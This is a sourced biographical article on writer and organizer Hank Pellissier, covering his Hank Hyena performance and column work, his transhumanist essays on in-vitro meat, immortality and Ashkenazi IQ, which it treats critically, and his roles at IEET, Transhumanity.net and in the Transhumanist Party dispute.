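# Hank Pellissier: from the Hank Hyena byline to transhumanist organizer

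## Hank Hyena: performance, humor and journalism in San Francisco, 1980s to 2010

Hank Pellissier is a writer, events producer and charity director in the San Francisco Bay Area. In the 1980s and 1990s he worked there as a performance artist and slam poet under the name Hank Hyena, which he also used for newspaper and web columns. From 2009 he wrote for transhumanist outlets. In 2012 he served as managing director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank that publishes essays online, and that October he set up the website Transhumanity.net. He then founded the Brighter Brains Institute, a nonprofit that started out with futurist conferences and became a humanist aid charity. It has been called Humanist Mutual Aid Network since 2023.

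Transhumanism is the view that people should use science and technology to exceed the present human limits of body, mind and lifespan. In a write-up of Pellissier's talk to the Humanist Society of Santa Barbara, Robert Bernstein quotes his joke that transhumanists "want to live forever and are willing to become robots to do it." Bernstein, also a transhumanist, added that the movement hopes for superhuman intelligence as well, which the joke leaves out. This hope is connected to the singularity, a predicted point at which smarter-than-human intelligence changes the world faster than people can foresee. Pellissier later used the idea to date his forecasts. The title of an e-book planned for August 2011 included "the Pre-Singularity Era 2010-2040", which suggests that he expected the singularity around 2040.

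Humanism, as Pellissier uses the word, is the secular view that people, not gods, are responsible for human fate and welfare. A humanist doesn't have to be a transhumanist and can be content with a normal lifespan and an unenhanced brain. Transhumanists don't have to be secular either. The Mormon Transhumanist Association, which published one of the fuller profiles of Pellissier, *Hank Pellissier*, combines transhumanism with religious faith. Pellissier was a humanist decades before he was a transhumanist. Bernstein reports that he grew up in a conservative Christian household and began to question that faith as a student at the University of California, Santa Barbara, in the early 1970s. He earned a bachelor's degree in history there and later a master's in humanities at California State University, Dominguez Hills.

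The fullest account of what he did next is a notice that IEET (2011) published on 15 April of that year, announcing his appointment as an affiliate scholar. It is a promotional biography that gives many titles and totals but hardly any dates, and it is probably based on what Pellissier told the institute. Some of it can be checked against press notices and Salon's online archive.

### The stage act

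Hyena did both performance art and slam poetry. Performance art in the small theaters and clubs of the period was often a solo act, something between a play, a stand-up set and a stunt. In a poetry slam, poets compete by performing their own work, and judges, usually picked from the audience, score them on the spot. IEET described his solo shows as "edgy" and said that he was a co-champion of the San Francisco Poetry Slam and that his performance pieces had toured eleven US states and six other countries. The same notice quotes the San Francisco Chronicle as calling him "San Francisco's performance art bad boy", but it gives no date or critic's name, so the phrase is best read as publicity.

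Most of the dated evidence of Hyena's performing career comes from 1991 and 1992. In 1991 he performed at the Cleveland Performance Art Festival. He also produced a "subversive" fashion show for a Mozart festival in San Francisco that year, the bicentenary of the composer's death. In May 1991 the Deseret News ran a Reuters story about the city's odder tributes to Mozart. In July 1992 Hyena took a show to the Burbage Theater in Los Angeles. The evidence for his career in the 1980s comes from later biographies.

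Besides performing as the bad boy on stage, Pellissier produced shows for other comedians. According to IEET, he spent five years running the Hyena Comedy Institute, which trained stand-up comedians and put on more than 80 shows, or about sixteen a year. Nobody seems to have published an independent count, but the number is modest enough to believe.

Critics saw different things in Hyena, partly because they reviewed different work. Don Shirley disliked the Burbage show. His Los Angeles Times review, published on 29 July 1992 under the headline "Kids' Stuff Gets the Best of Hank Hyena", called the performer "childish instead of childlike." Shirley seems to have thought that a grown man could do something worthwhile with a child's way of seeing, but that Hyena had not managed it that night.

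The Outlaw Bible of American Poetry, a large 1999 anthology of Beat, slam and other anti-academic verse, includes poetry by Hyena. John Strausbaugh, judging the poems in print rather than in performance, was harsh about the book as a whole in New York Press but counted Hyena among the "better representatives of the 90s shout-it-out school of poetry". This is limited praise, since it ranks Hyena only within that school. The review is sometimes dated 2015, but a web archive saved a copy on 9 March 2000, so Strausbaugh must have written it in 1999 or early 2000, while the Hyena byline was still active.

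The warmest praise comes from a colleague, Mat Honan, a co-founder of the web magazine GettingIt.com. He remembered Hyena as "insanely funny" and willing to do, and write about, "literally, anything" an editor asked. Honan had commissioned the work and liked Hyena, so his account isn't a review like the other two, but it is better evidence of how Hyena worked. Writing about one's own stunts is a form of gonzo journalism, in which the writer takes part in the story, and it is an obvious second career for a performance artist.

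### The columns

Besides GettingIt.com, Hyena wrote for at least three San Francisco outlets around the turn of the century. He had two columns on SFGate, the San Francisco Chronicle's website, called "Urban Animal" and "Odd Barkings", both plays on his pen name. He also wrote the monthly "Frisco Utopia" for the paper SF Metropolitan and "Naked World", which IEET described as a daily column, for the web magazine Salon. Salon described him as "a former columnist for SF Gate" in the author's note under his February 2000 pieces, so the SFGate columns had ended by then, unless Salon revised the note later.

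Salon's *Naked World* (2000), an index page, supports the claim that "Naked World" was daily. It lists five items for one week and includes a request for readers to send "Hank" a tale or a tip. The heading gives the week of 24 January, but the first item appeared on 8 February, the third on 4 February and the fifth on 2 February. Excluding the weekend, those dates leave exactly one weekday for each of the other two items, "You'll never meet Mr. Right with your bed facing north" and "The panty police nab one of their own".

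Hyena had to produce an item every weekday about sex and nudity around the world, so the column relied on other people's reporting rather than first-hand experience. *Stressed sailor, bored waitress bare all* (2000), for example, retells two recent news stories about streakers. In the first, from an Australian news agency, a 29-year-old petty officer on leave after 40 days off East Timor drinks all afternoon, accepts a dare and dances on the field during a football match in Darwin, in front of 14,000 people. In the second, from the Times of London, a 22-year-old waitress strolls naked through the world indoor bowls championship in Norfolk and kisses both players.

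Hyena's own contribution is partly wordplay. The sailor has been "boozing with buddies" and wears "nothing but his Nikes"; the waitress is a "fleeced femme"; streaking is "a trend with long legs". The constant alliteration reads as if it were written to be spoken aloud, which is unsurprising from a slam poet. But by pairing the two stories, he also shows how differently the streakers were treated. The sailor was taken to court, fined $400 and lectured by a magistrate about the maturity of the armed forces, while the waitress got friendly headlines and no charges. Hyena asks whether she was punished like the sailor, answers "Quite the opposite", and closes with the officials' joke that they had studied the incident "on 43 occasions, including slow motion replay". He doesn't ask why the two cases went differently, beyond remarking that crowds prefer female streakers, especially pretty ones.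 He also says the habit thrives "particularly in Anglo nations", but the only evidence in the piece is one Australian and one Englishwoman.

Four days later, Hyena wrote about forced marriage in the same column, without jokes. *Burkina Faso women break their silence on forced vows* (2000) was prompted by a meeting of the Committee on the Elimination of Discrimination against Women, the United Nations body that reviews how countries treat women. Burkina Faso's 1991 constitution guaranteed equality, but Hyena explains that the guarantee reached few people because 84.6 percent of the population lived in the countryside, and 92 percent of women could not read, had no money for a lawyer and lived far from any court. Forced marriage was already illegal, but many of its victims had no way of knowing that. He also reports good news, including the committee's praise for the country's work against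 female genital mutilation.

As in the streaker item, Hyena takes a press report (here one from M2 Presswire, dated 28 January), keeps the figures and the best quotation, and adds his own framing. His haste shows in the first sentence, which puts Burkina Faso in Central Africa instead of West Africa. Toward the end he goes beyond his source, writing that women activists "deserve to be optimistic" because migration to the towns is educating people and wearing away old prejudices. He cites nobody for this. The one figure that follows, 10 women among the 111 members of the National Assembly, gives this claim little support, and he himself calls such gains "tiny inroads". In a good part of his later output, Pellissier would likewise pick a social trend and project it forward to a better world. IEET would list "forecasting trends" first among the things he enjoyed.

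Other items in the column fell between these two in tone. Salon's *AIDS killing supposedly celibate priests* (2000) opens with a mock deduction that if celibacy is the best protection against risky sex, Catholic priests ought to be among the safest people alive. It then cites a confidential survey that the Kansas City Star mailed to 3,000 priests. More than 800 replied, and 58 percent of those knew at least one priest who had died of an AIDS-related illness. Nearly three quarters of the priests did not answer, and those who knew a priest who had died may well have been more likely to reply. The subheading is fairly careful for a column with a leering title, since it confines the figure to clerics "who answered".

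By 2010 Pellissier was writing a column under his own name, "Local Intelligence", in the San Francisco edition of the New York Times. One installment, "Black Power Statue", ran on 29 August 2010. He still had the column when IEET announced his appointment in April 2011. The Mormon Transhumanist Association also lists GreatSchools.org, a website for parents, among the outlets he wrote for. He was still using the Hank Hyena byline, by then for futurist essays in H+ Magazine.

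### Festivals and the Kids' Co-op

Pellissier had meanwhile been putting on festivals. IEET credits him with starting the SF DADA Festival, named for the absurdist art movement of the First World War, and an event called North Beach Street Utopia, after the San Francisco neighborhood. He also used "Utopia" in the title of his SF Metropolitan column and later for a book of transhumanist proposals. The other festivals IEET lists were about religion or atheism: a Buddhist festival, a festival of Muslim performance and, in 2009, an Atheist Film Festival, which he co-produced. IEET called the film festival the world's first, which is hard to verify. Pellissier had left Christianity, and IEET gives his master's degree as "Humanities/Religious Studies". The range of festivals suggests that he didn't want only to mock believers.

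Pellissier founded the Kids' Co-op as a nonprofit. According to IEET, it launched two preschools in San Francisco and sent money, food and school supplies to ten places abroad, most of them in the Philippines. The project there also included buying seven hectares (about 17 acres) of farmland so that a village of Mangyan, the indigenous peoples of the island of Mindoro, could support itself. Farmland can feed people long after a shipment of food runs out, provided they keep the land, which depends a good deal on who holds the title. IEET did not name the owner or the village, or say how much the land produced or how many people lived from it.

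It gave no year either. The notice shows that the land purchase took place before April 2011, and so before the Brighter Brains Institute existed. The purchase may have come before or after Pellissier's first transhumanist essays in 2009. The approach outlasted the Co-op. In the Santa Barbara talk years later, Pellissier said his charity was helping the Aeta, another indigenous people of the Philippines, take up farming. Bernstein noted that it was giving them fruit trees to plant.

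## Transhumanist essays and books, from 2009

Pellissier joined the transhumanist movement under his stage name and kept his stage manner. His first futurist essays ran in H+ Magazine, whose title is the movement's shorthand for "humanity plus". According to an early version of the Wikipedia article about him, he published 22 essays there in 2009 and 2010. In 2011 he wrote about 30 more for IEET. When IEET made him an affiliate scholar that April, it called him one of its blog's "most prolific and provocative writers" and said he liked to argue online with readers who disputed his essays.

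The same notice lists the "Extropist Manifesto" as a work he co-wrote. The title refers to Extropianism, an early form of transhumanism that goes back to at least 1988. Extropians value reason and optimism, and would rather press ahead with new technology than wait. In *Transhumanism*, a guide to the movement's schools of thought, Pellissier (2015) still described himself as "certainly Extropian". The guide misnames the school's founding text as the "Principles of Entropy", although Extropians chose their name as the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down.

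On 13 June 2010 he spoke as Hank Hyena on "Global Transhumanism" at the H+ Summit, a two-day conference at Harvard. Scarlato (2010) took notes in *Day 2 Morning Liveblogging H+ Summit*. Hyena spoke without slides, going country by country through what each had to offer a transhumanist. He said Russia had cronics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later. The Dutch led in growing meat in laboratories, and South Korea was building "farmscrapers", or high-rise farms. He reported that cryonics mostly puzzled Indians because they still believed in reincarnation. For France, he cited its nuclear power and the longevity record of a woman who smoked.

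In Scarlato's notes, Hyena's talk seems more like a comic's tour of the world than an argument, but the format left little time for one. The New Atlantis (2010), a journal critical of transhumanism, complained that most of the several dozen speakers got only ten minutes and that almost all the talks felt rushed. An organizer even interrupted Hyena's slot to announce that Humanity+, the association behind the summit, had reacquired H+ Magazine.

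### In-vitro meat

H+ Magazine published Hyena's "Eight Ways In-Vitro Meat Will Change Our Lives" on 17 November 2009, and several blogs picked it up within days. In-vitro meat, now usually called cultivated meat, is animal tissue grown from cells in a vat. It barely existed at the time. *Soylent Hamburgers Are Made from Test Tubes* (Gordon, 2009), in the Utne Reader, reported that scientists had produced something like soggy pork and that rules barred them from tasting it.

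Hyena left that problem to the scientists. In his opening lines, which Ryan (2009) forwarded to a mailing list in *Eight Ways In-Vitro Meat will Change Our Lives*, he tells the reader to stab, sniff and bite the "Future Flesh" on their plate. In the revised version that IEET published in March 2012, he writes, "I jump past artificial tissue issues". The essay therefore assumes that the meat is good and cheap, and forecasts what else would change. That is a fair way to think about a technology, but it makes nearly everything in the essay depend on the price. He puts this at half the price of ordinary meat, citing only unnamed "predictors".

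He predicts that the price of vat meat will end ranching. Once it costs less than meat from livestock, nobody would buy the latter, just as kerosene drove out whale oil in the 1870s, and a $2 trillion industry would shut down. Ranchers would slaughter their herds while the carcasses were still worth something. Outbreaks of swine flu and mad cow disease would speed this up by frightening the public into demanding the destruction of the remaining animals. Ranch hands would move to the cities, where some would find work designing meat factories. Rural land would become nearly worthless and turn into forest, hemp fields and cheap vacation homes. City people, used to fresh meat from neighborhood factories, would want local vegetables too, and the farmscrapers built to grow them would cripple the remaining rural farms.

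The first step is the weak one. Few people cared whether kerosene or whale oil lit their lamps, but people do care what they eat, and many already pay extra for beef over chicken. Hyena partly admits this when he predicts that Americans will first accept the new meat in Spam cans and hot dogs, because they already think of those as mysterious and artificial. If disgust is strong enough to determine what form the product takes, a lower price may not be enough for it to replace ordinary meat.

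Pellissier often jokes where his argument is missing a step. On health, he promises that nobody will choke on in-vitro meat because it has no bones or gristle, then adds that steak causes about 90 percent of deaths by choking on meat. A boneless steak from a vat would presumably be just as easy to choke on. On the environment, h+ Magazine's *Eight Ways In-Vitro Meat will Change Our Lives* (2009) mixes toilet humor with percentages, such as livestock's 65 percent share of nitrous oxide and 37 percent share of methane. One blogger, in *Changing our lives in 8 simple ways, or so they say* (2009), found this passage "a little less than professional" but thought the eight points worth discussing. The humor also makes it easy to laugh without checking the arithmetic. The 2012 version says that the United States kills 40 billion animals a year, "for example, one million chickens per hour", but a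 million an hour comes to less than nine billion a year.

Hyena's punning predictions about trade follow a sensible rule. Argentina "will bellow" and New Zealand "will bleat" because they sell meat from live animals. He expects countries that process food well or import a lot of meat to gain, especially Japan. He also predicts that Pakistan and Kenya will lose their hide exports, while South Korea will sell more synthetic leather.

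He then turns to taboo meats. If nobody has to farm or kill the animal, he argues, people can eat any species, including snow leopards and Komodo dragons. He says some researchers believe this could extend to extinct animals, and he pictures "DinoBurgers" at children's parties, though no dinosaur DNA has survived to make them from. He also includes human meat, imagining lovers who grow sausages overnight from their mingled tissues in a kitchen appliance like a bread machine. The joke raises a real question, because the usual objections to cannibalism are about killing people or desecrating their bodies, and neither applies to cells given willingly. Disgust remains, but Hyena simply predicts that "every hipster" will get over it.

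Pellissier lists animal suffering last, reasoning that vegetarians are only 1 or 2 percent of the population. He did his own reporting on this point, contacting vegetarian groups in Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands, all of which supported the technology.

The 2012 version has nine ways instead of eight. The addition is probably "Space Shmeat", a short item about protein for astronauts that has little to do with the rest. The 2009 text, as quoted in the Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Test-tube T-bones* (2009), claimed that saturated fat "kills us". Hyena softened this in 2012 to say that many nutritionists believe it might. In 2009 he also predicted that the meat would arrive in "3-10 years", meaning between 2012 and 2019. By March 2012 the early end of that range was close and there was nothing to buy, so he changed the prediction to ten years, or 2022.

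His forecasts of when cultivated meat would go on sale were fairly accurate. In August 2013, Mark Post of Maastricht University served a single laboratory-grown burger in London. Google co-founder Sergey Brin paid the roughly €250,000 it cost. The first commercial sale came in December 2020, when a restaurant in Singapore served cultivated chicken. That was about a year later than his 2009 forecast and a little over a year earlier than his 2012 one.

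But both versions wrongly predicted that the meat would arrive as a *cheaper* protein. Six years after the first sale, cultivated meat is still a niche product that has not undercut farmed meat on price, and the ranches are still there. Hyena also wrongly expected Europe to come first, partly because Europeans already eat snails and haggis. Singapore was first and the United States second, in 2023, the year Italy banned the product. Americans first encountered it as chicken in two upscale restaurants, one of them in San Francisco, and not in a Spam can. In 2024 Florida and Alabama banned its sale. The essay describes a panicked public turning against cattle, but it never considers that governments might ban cultivated meat to protect ranchers.

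### The singularity and AI

Pellissier often mentioned the singularity, mostly as a date or a punch line, but rarely said what he thought of it. His plainest remarks are in *Transhumanist Hank Pellissier on Being an “Atheist Missionary”*, a 2016 interview by Xiao for The Humanist. In it, he calls his joke about transhumanists and robots a half-serious definition. He also says transhumanists are often optimistic forecasters. For example, he says "many believe" the singularity will come around 2045, when AI smarter than humans will easily solve problems that stump people, but he doesn't say whether he believes this himself.

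The date is best known from the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) recounts that he has repeatedly forecast an AI that can do everything a human can by 2029. He says that by 2045 people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with the machines.

When Pellissier speaks for himself in the interview, he wants less than Kurzweil's merger, which changes the brain most of all. He would prefer not to die, or to die only when he was willing. He would accept an artificial heart, other artificial organs and an unbreakable metal skeleton, provided that his "brain and feelings remained human."

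His 2015 guide to transhumanism suggests the same. It describes Singularitarianism as the belief that runaway machine superintelligence will cause a sudden change, and that people should act beforehand to make sure it benefits humans. Pellissier then drew a pie chart of his own allegiances: 44 percent "Transhumanist Effective Altruist", which in the guide means someone who wants to abolish suffering in all sentient life; 22 percent survivalist, meaning that he put living longer first; 22 percent democratic; and 12 percent Singularitarian. The chart shows his sympathies but not how likely he thought a singularity was, since someone could be certain that one was coming and still care more about poverty.

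The Lifeboat Foundation's notice for the essay collection *Human Destiny is to Eliminate Death* lists Pellissier as one of its authors and as the founder of Immortal Life, the website that compiled it.

In June 2014, Pellissier co-produced a conference on risks to human survival, which gave him a good opportunity to write about the dangers of AI. One announcement, *Global existential risks and radical futures conference*, warned that there was still no theory of "FAI", or friendly AI, meaning a superintelligence that would reliably act in humanity's interest. Pellissier (2014), in *Global Catastrophic Risk conference*, puts "Unfriendly AI" first in a list of possible catastrophes, ahead of pandemics and nuclear war. But the list is comic, and he notes that the keynote speaker, Seth Baum, considered nuclear war the most imminent threat. In his own talk, Pellissier called for a future without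 poverty. No sustained argument by him about AI risk, or about how to control AI, has been found.

### Invent Utopia Now

Pellissier collected some of his essays in an e-book, *Invent Utopia Now*. Its subtitle, "Transhumanist Suggestions for the Pre-Singularity Era", closely resembles that of the e-book planned for August 2011, so the two may be the same book under different names. His author's note at the e-book seller Everand lists *Invent Utopia Now* and his book on Ashkenazi Jews, but not the 2011 title.

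The blurb on the IEET site calls his outlook "hedonist-transhumanist-egalitarian" and says that he backs up his essays with data and "optimistic imagination". The topics include sexbots, in-vitro meat, Israel, licenses for parents, women-only leadership, public nudity, artificial wombs and cryonics. He had already covered public nudity at Salon. Several of the other topics concern who gets to have children, and how. The three parts of the label don't always fit together. A license for parents means little unless somebody can refuse one, and women-only leadership would exclude half the population by sex. An egalitarian might accept either for the sake of a fairer result, but would have to explain why.

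### The e-book on Ashkenazi Jews and IQ

The other e-book, *Why is the IQ of Ashkenazi Jews so High?*, grew out of an IEET essay of the same title. Ashkenazi Jews are descended from the Jews of medieval Germany and, later, eastern Europe. Pellissier (2011) offered eight explanations for their high average scores on intelligence tests. Readers, many of them professors by his account, then sent him more, and Pellissier (2013) lists twenty. The 2013 version was the nineteenth most viewed article on the IEET site that year.

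The average IQ is 100, and about two thirds of people score within 15 points of it. Pellissier cites estimates of the Ashkenazi average from 107 to 115. He says it is "irrefutably true" that Ashkenazi Jews have superior intelligence, and in the 2011 version he adds that people who can't follow the data probably have an IQ of about 85 themselves.

Pellissier's figures differ between versions of the essay. *Ashkenazic Jews are Smarter*, another wording of it, puts the median Ashkenazi IQ at 117, almost 20 percent above the global average, which implies a global average of about 98. The IEET versions give 115 and a global average of 79.1, a number from the psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen, whose national IQ estimates other researchers have criticized for relying on poor samples. The gap is nearly twice as large in the IEET versions, even though their Ashkenazi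 figure is lower.

A difference of a few points in average IQ greatly changes how many people score at the top of the scale. Pellissier shifts the whole bell curve up by 17 points and concludes that Ashkenazim are more than five times as likely as other people to reach 130, the minimum for the high-IQ society Mensa. On a normal curve, a 17-point shift would make them about eight times as likely. If their average is 110, which the writer Charles Murray called a plausible compromise, they would be about four times as likely, and with Lynn's estimate of 107.5, about three times.

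About eight of the twenty explanations involve selection, meaning that cleverer people left more descendants within the community. In one, Christian rulers kept Jews out of farming for some 900 years, pushing them into trade and finance, where those who were good with numbers prospered and raised larger families. In another, an order in 64 AD that all boys must go to school led families who couldn't afford it, or whose sons couldn't keep up, to leave Judaism. The most technical explanation comes from the anthropologists Gregory Cochran, Jason Hardy and Henry Harpending. Some inherited diseases common among Ashkenazim, such as Tay-Sachs and Gaucher's, affect people with two copies of a mutation. On this theory, a single copy promotes nerve cell growth and makes the carrier cleverer.

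The other twelve or so are about upbringing and circumstances: studying the Talmud, living in cities, learning several languages, playing chess and music, and growing up in families that expect success.

His evidence is very mixed. He draws on books, published studies and an email interview with Cochran, who told him that particular mutations like Gaucher's explained only a fraction of the difference. Much of his other evidence is a tally of Nobel Prizes and university places, which measures achievement rather than IQ. Three of the twenty explanations come from people who commented on websites under screen names. One of them, "zeev from jew york city", thought that empathetic rabbis had helped. Pellissier acknowledges that he sometimes has only a screen name to credit. He decides that the explanations are "possibly all correct" without testing them against each other.

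Pellissier himself reports that Sephardic Jews, whose roots are mostly in Spain and Portugal, score no higher than northern Europeans. But Sephardim share the Talmud, the ancient schooling rule, the dietary laws and the married rabbis with Ashkenazim, so those things, whatever good they did, can't explain why Ashkenazim in particular score higher.

Researchers have criticized the genetic theory most of all. Ferguson (2008), in *How Jews Became Smart*, argues that chance can explain why the disease genes are common. When a population shrinks to a few people and then grows again, whatever genes those few carried spread with their descendants. He finds so many weak steps in the theory that he calls it "highly unlikely". *The Chosen People*, a Times Higher Education review of a book in which Lynn makes a similar case, objects that outstanding Jewish achievement is limited to western Europe and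 North America since about 1850. Genes that had been building up for centuries should have had visible effects earlier and in more places.

There is less agreement about the scores themselves. The encyclopedia article *Ashkenazi Jewish intelligence* quotes Ferguson, who accepts that most studies find a higher average than for other white people but considers the size of the difference unknown. It also quotes a review by Nisbett and colleagues, who see "little good evidence" about Ashkenazi IQ levels. Pellissier wrote in 2013 that Jewish success at the Nobel Prizes was accelerating, but the encyclopedia article reports work by Chad and Brym that found fewer Jewish PhDs and spelling-bee winners in the United States since the 1970s. A drop within two generations is much too fast for genetic change, and Chad and Brym think cultural theories can't explain it either.

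Pellissier himself was interested in the causes that anyone could copy. He asks why other families don't play chess in the evening, listen to classical music, learn foreign languages and watch what they eat, and whether humanity would become "enhanced" if they did. This would be a form of transhumanism that needs no technology. He calculates that Ashkenazi Jews have won 117 times their share of Nobel Prizes, and jokes that a world made up entirely of them would have 117 times as many geniuses: "INSTANT SINGULARITY! Without any help from AI". The calculation works only if the prizes follow from something in the people themselves, wherever they live. But if schools, languages and family income matter as much as he goes on to say, the number also reflects who had access to good universities and laboratories.

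## Managing the IEET and founding Transhumanity.net, 2012 to 2016

In 2012 Pellissier went from writing for IEET to running it day to day. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the bioethicist James Hughes had set up the institute in 2004 as an American nonprofit. Both had also led the World Transhumanist Association, which later became Humanity+. The association campaigned, while IEET was meant to be more academic. In its *2023 Progress Report 2024 Plans* (2024), IEET still describes itself as a think tank that promotes ideas about how technological progress can make people freer and happier, to which its mission statement adds "in democratic societies".

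IEET calls its outlook technoprogressive, meaning it favors human enhancement and new technology along with equality and democratic control. Suppose a company invents a drug that adds thirty years to life. A libertarian transhumanist would mostly want the government not to interfere, while a technoprogressive would also ask who had tested the drug and whether poor people could get it. IEET didn't require its contributors to share this view, and some of them weren't transhumanists at all.

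Hughes, as executive director, set the institute's direction, and the managing director handled daily business. In Pellissier's time, much of that business was the website. When he resigned in 2016, IEET told anyone submitting an article to email his successor directly, "as per usual business". Wesley J. Smith, a conservative lawyer, thought much of what IEET's writers produced was nonsense but counted the site among the most active in transhumanism. Pellissier already wrote for it so often that he was an obvious choice to keep it supplied with articles. In 2014 the institute also led or co-sponsored five conferences, including the June meeting on existential risks that Pellissier co-produced in Piedmont, near Oakland.

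### Two terms in the same job

According to the early version of the Wikipedia article about Pellissier, he left the post in October 2012 to start Transhumanity.net. Kris Notaro replaced him early that month, so this first term lasted nine or ten months at most. But on 12 April 2016, IEET (2016) announced that Pellissier had resigned as managing director, "following years of dedicated professional leadership and management", and that Steven Umbrello, previously the assistant managing director, would take over. If both accounts are right, Pellissier must have returned to the post in between.

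The date of his return is not established, but it was probably after 3 July 2013, because a Lifeboat Foundation biography posted that day lists the IEET job among his past ones. The word "years" in IEET's farewell notice would fit a return in late 2013 or 2014 better than one in late 2015. But IEET may have been adding his two terms together, and people tend to be generous in farewell notices. IEET wrote only that he was leaving because he wanted to move his career in another direction. By then his own charity was working in Uganda.

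Umbrello has held the post for more than ten years, far longer than Pellissier could have. Umbrello's 4TU profile, *Steven Umbrello*, describes him as a research fellow at the University of Turin who applies the theology of the Jesuit philosopher Bernard Lonergan to artificial intelligence. Under him, IEET has moved toward university partnerships and funded fellowships.

### Transhumanity.net

At Transhumanity.net, Pellissier drew on largely the same writers as he had at IEET. By the following July, its staff editors included Franco Cortese, who had also written for IEET and H+ Magazine, and Gennady Stolyarov II, a libertarian essayist who edited his own magazine, The Rational Argumentator. Joern Pallensen, who argued that vegetarians live longer and happier lives, wrote for both Transhumanity.net and IEET.

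Pellissier also wrote many articles himself while editing other people's work. In July 2013, the Lifeboat Foundation credited him with more than 120 futurist articles across IEET, H+ Magazine, Transhumanity.net, the World Future Society and a newer site, ImmortalLife.info. If about 50 of those were the H+ essays and the 2011 IEET essays, most of the remaining 70 or so probably date from the eighteen months before the count, a rate of nearly one a week. The total may include essays he published on more than one site.

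Transhumanity.net passed to Zero State, a transhumanist community founded by Amon Twyman, in either February or late 2013, depending on the source. The July biography supports the earlier date because it already calls Pellissier the site's *former* director, though he could have stopped running the site some months before he formally gave it up. In June 2014 Zero State passed the site to its third owner in under two years, a group called the Foundation, which relaunched it in August.

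### ImmortalLife.info and the anthology

Pellissier then started a more specialized site, ImmortalLife.info, in 2013. It was for immortalists, who think people should try to end involuntary death, whether by curing aging or by replacing the body with something more durable. He reportedly sold the site to Giovanni Santostasi that June.

Pellissier edited *Human Destiny is to Eliminate Death* from debates held at ImmortalLife.info and essays by the site's contributors. The Center for Transhumanity, an imprint, published it. The Lifeboat Foundation announced the book on 3 July 2013, shortly after the site's reported sale, but still called Pellissier the site's senior editor. The announcement also lists Cortese and Eric Schulke as the "previous" managing directors near the top and as the current ones further down. A change of owner in June would explain this if somebody updated the opening but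 not the older biographies. Pellissier could also have stayed on as editor after selling.

The announcement mentions ten debates and 36 essays, but the table of contents has only nine debates. Pellissier wrote six essays, more than anyone else. He also attracted some well-known contributors, including Martine Rothblatt, the founder of the satellite radio company Sirius, and Mike Perry, who had worked for the cryonics company Alcor since 1989.

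Most of the debates are about what immortality, if achieved, would do to a familiar institution, much as Hyena had written about what cheap vat meat would do to ranchers. One is about marriage, since a promise to stay together "till death" would no longer have an end. Another is about whether life imprisonment would become too sadistic, since a life sentence for someone who can't die of old age might last for centuries. A third is about whether people would still have children. If they did, and hardly anyone died, the population would keep growing, so this may be the hardest of the questions for an immortalist.

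Only a few of the debates concern how to get there. One is about whether governments or private investors would pay for ending death, a question on which technoprogressives and libertarians would be expected to disagree. Stolyarov contributed an essay proposing six libertarian reforms. Pellissier listed 30 billionaires and asked which of them would end aging. It is surprising that an egalitarian looked to billionaires, although they had the money.

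Another debate is about whether immortalists should ridicule their opponents as "deathists" and "suicidalists". Pellissier, the editor, seems to think they should. Two of his own essays are titled "Wake Up, Deathists! — You DO Want to LIVE for 10,000 Years!" and "People Who Don't Want to Live Forever are Just 'Suicidal'". But someone who would be content to die at 95 doesn't want to die today, and may be doing a good deal to avoid it. Pellissier's position in the 2016 Humanist interview, that he might die once he was willing, allows for a person who has had enough of life.

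His other essays in the book are more practical. He ranked towns for a long and healthy life, wrote about using 23andMe's genetic tests to put off death, and asked whether his future at sixty would be "short and messy, or long and glorious". The Lifeboat Foundation described the book as the first in a series of quarterly anthologies, but no later volume has been found.

### The Transhumanist Party

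In October 2014 Zoltan Istvan, a futurist and novelist, founded the Transhumanist Party in the United States. Pellissier served as its secretary but later turned against Istvan and attacked his candidacy for president. Istvan writes on his archived party website that the first officers were chosen on 3 December 2014 and that they voted that month to make him the party's presidential candidate. If Pellissier was secretary from the start, he was one of the few people entitled to vote on the candidacy.

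The quarrel, which IEET had anticipated, became public in the autumn of 2015. On 26 September, IEET ran an essay by Stolyarov (2015), *Why Transhumanists Should Not Endorse the Two Party System*. Its management added a note that IEET endorsed no party or candidate but would invite essays from several points of view, particularly on Istvan's candidacy. American charities lose their tax exemption if they take sides in elections, so IEET had little choice but to stay neutral. If Pellissier was managing director again by then, he could oppose Istvan only as a private person.

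On 12 October Twyman, who now led the Transhumanist Party in Britain, published a post criticizing Istvan for speaking for the whole party without consulting anyone. Vice's *The Transhumanist Movement Is Having an Identity Crisis* reported that Twyman objected less to Istvan's opinions than to his presenting them as everybody's. Istvan put conquering death first, and Twyman pointed out that not all transhumanists do. Pellissier could not easily make the same complaint, because he had called the doubters suicidal two years earlier, so he challenged the party's legal standing instead.

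Pellissier told Vice that Istvan's party "is a LLC that is legally a PAC". An LLC is a limited liability company, and a PAC, or political action committee, raises and spends money on elections without being a party. Pellissier argued that Istvan was breaking the rules of the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which oversees campaign finance, by advertising this company as a political party. He also said that Istvan couldn't legally be both chairman and candidate if the party were properly constituted. He and other opponents, whom he was reluctant to name, were having a legal research paper drawn up.

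Istvan later confirmed much of this. He wrote on his website that an LLC, the Transhumanist National Committee, ran the party. In November 2016 he defended his record in Motherboard's *Revolutionary Politics Are Necessary for Transhumanism to Succeed*, and he agreed that the FEC had not approved the party. He had tried to register at the commission's headquarters in Washington, but a director told him he would need state parties, declared candidates, a lot of paperwork and funded bank accounts. The director gave him a manual of more than 100 pages, which Istvan threw in a trash bin. His website still displays a quotation, which he attributes to the United Nations, calling the party "legally recognized".

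Pellissier was right that the party wasn't officially a party. Nobody seems to have settled whether Istvan broke the law by calling it one, and the FEC declined to comment to Vice. The claim about holding both posts is weaker, since Vice reported no statute or regulation to support it. When the reporter asked Pellissier to clarify some details, a dozen or so transhumanists began arguing by email about whether the movement should be in politics at all, and eventually seemed to forget that the reporter was reading their emails.

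Lincoln Cannon, a co-founder of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, criticized Istvan on other grounds. His petition, *Transhumanists Should Disavow Zoltan* (Cannon, 2015), accused Istvan of misrepresenting transhumanism, promoting cultural hostility and acting unilaterally. It also disavowed the party for as long as the party remained under "authoritarian control". Religious transhumanists had particular reason to dislike the campaign, because Istvan blamed religious politicians for neglecting medical research. He argued that people who expect to go to heaven feel less urgency about curing death.

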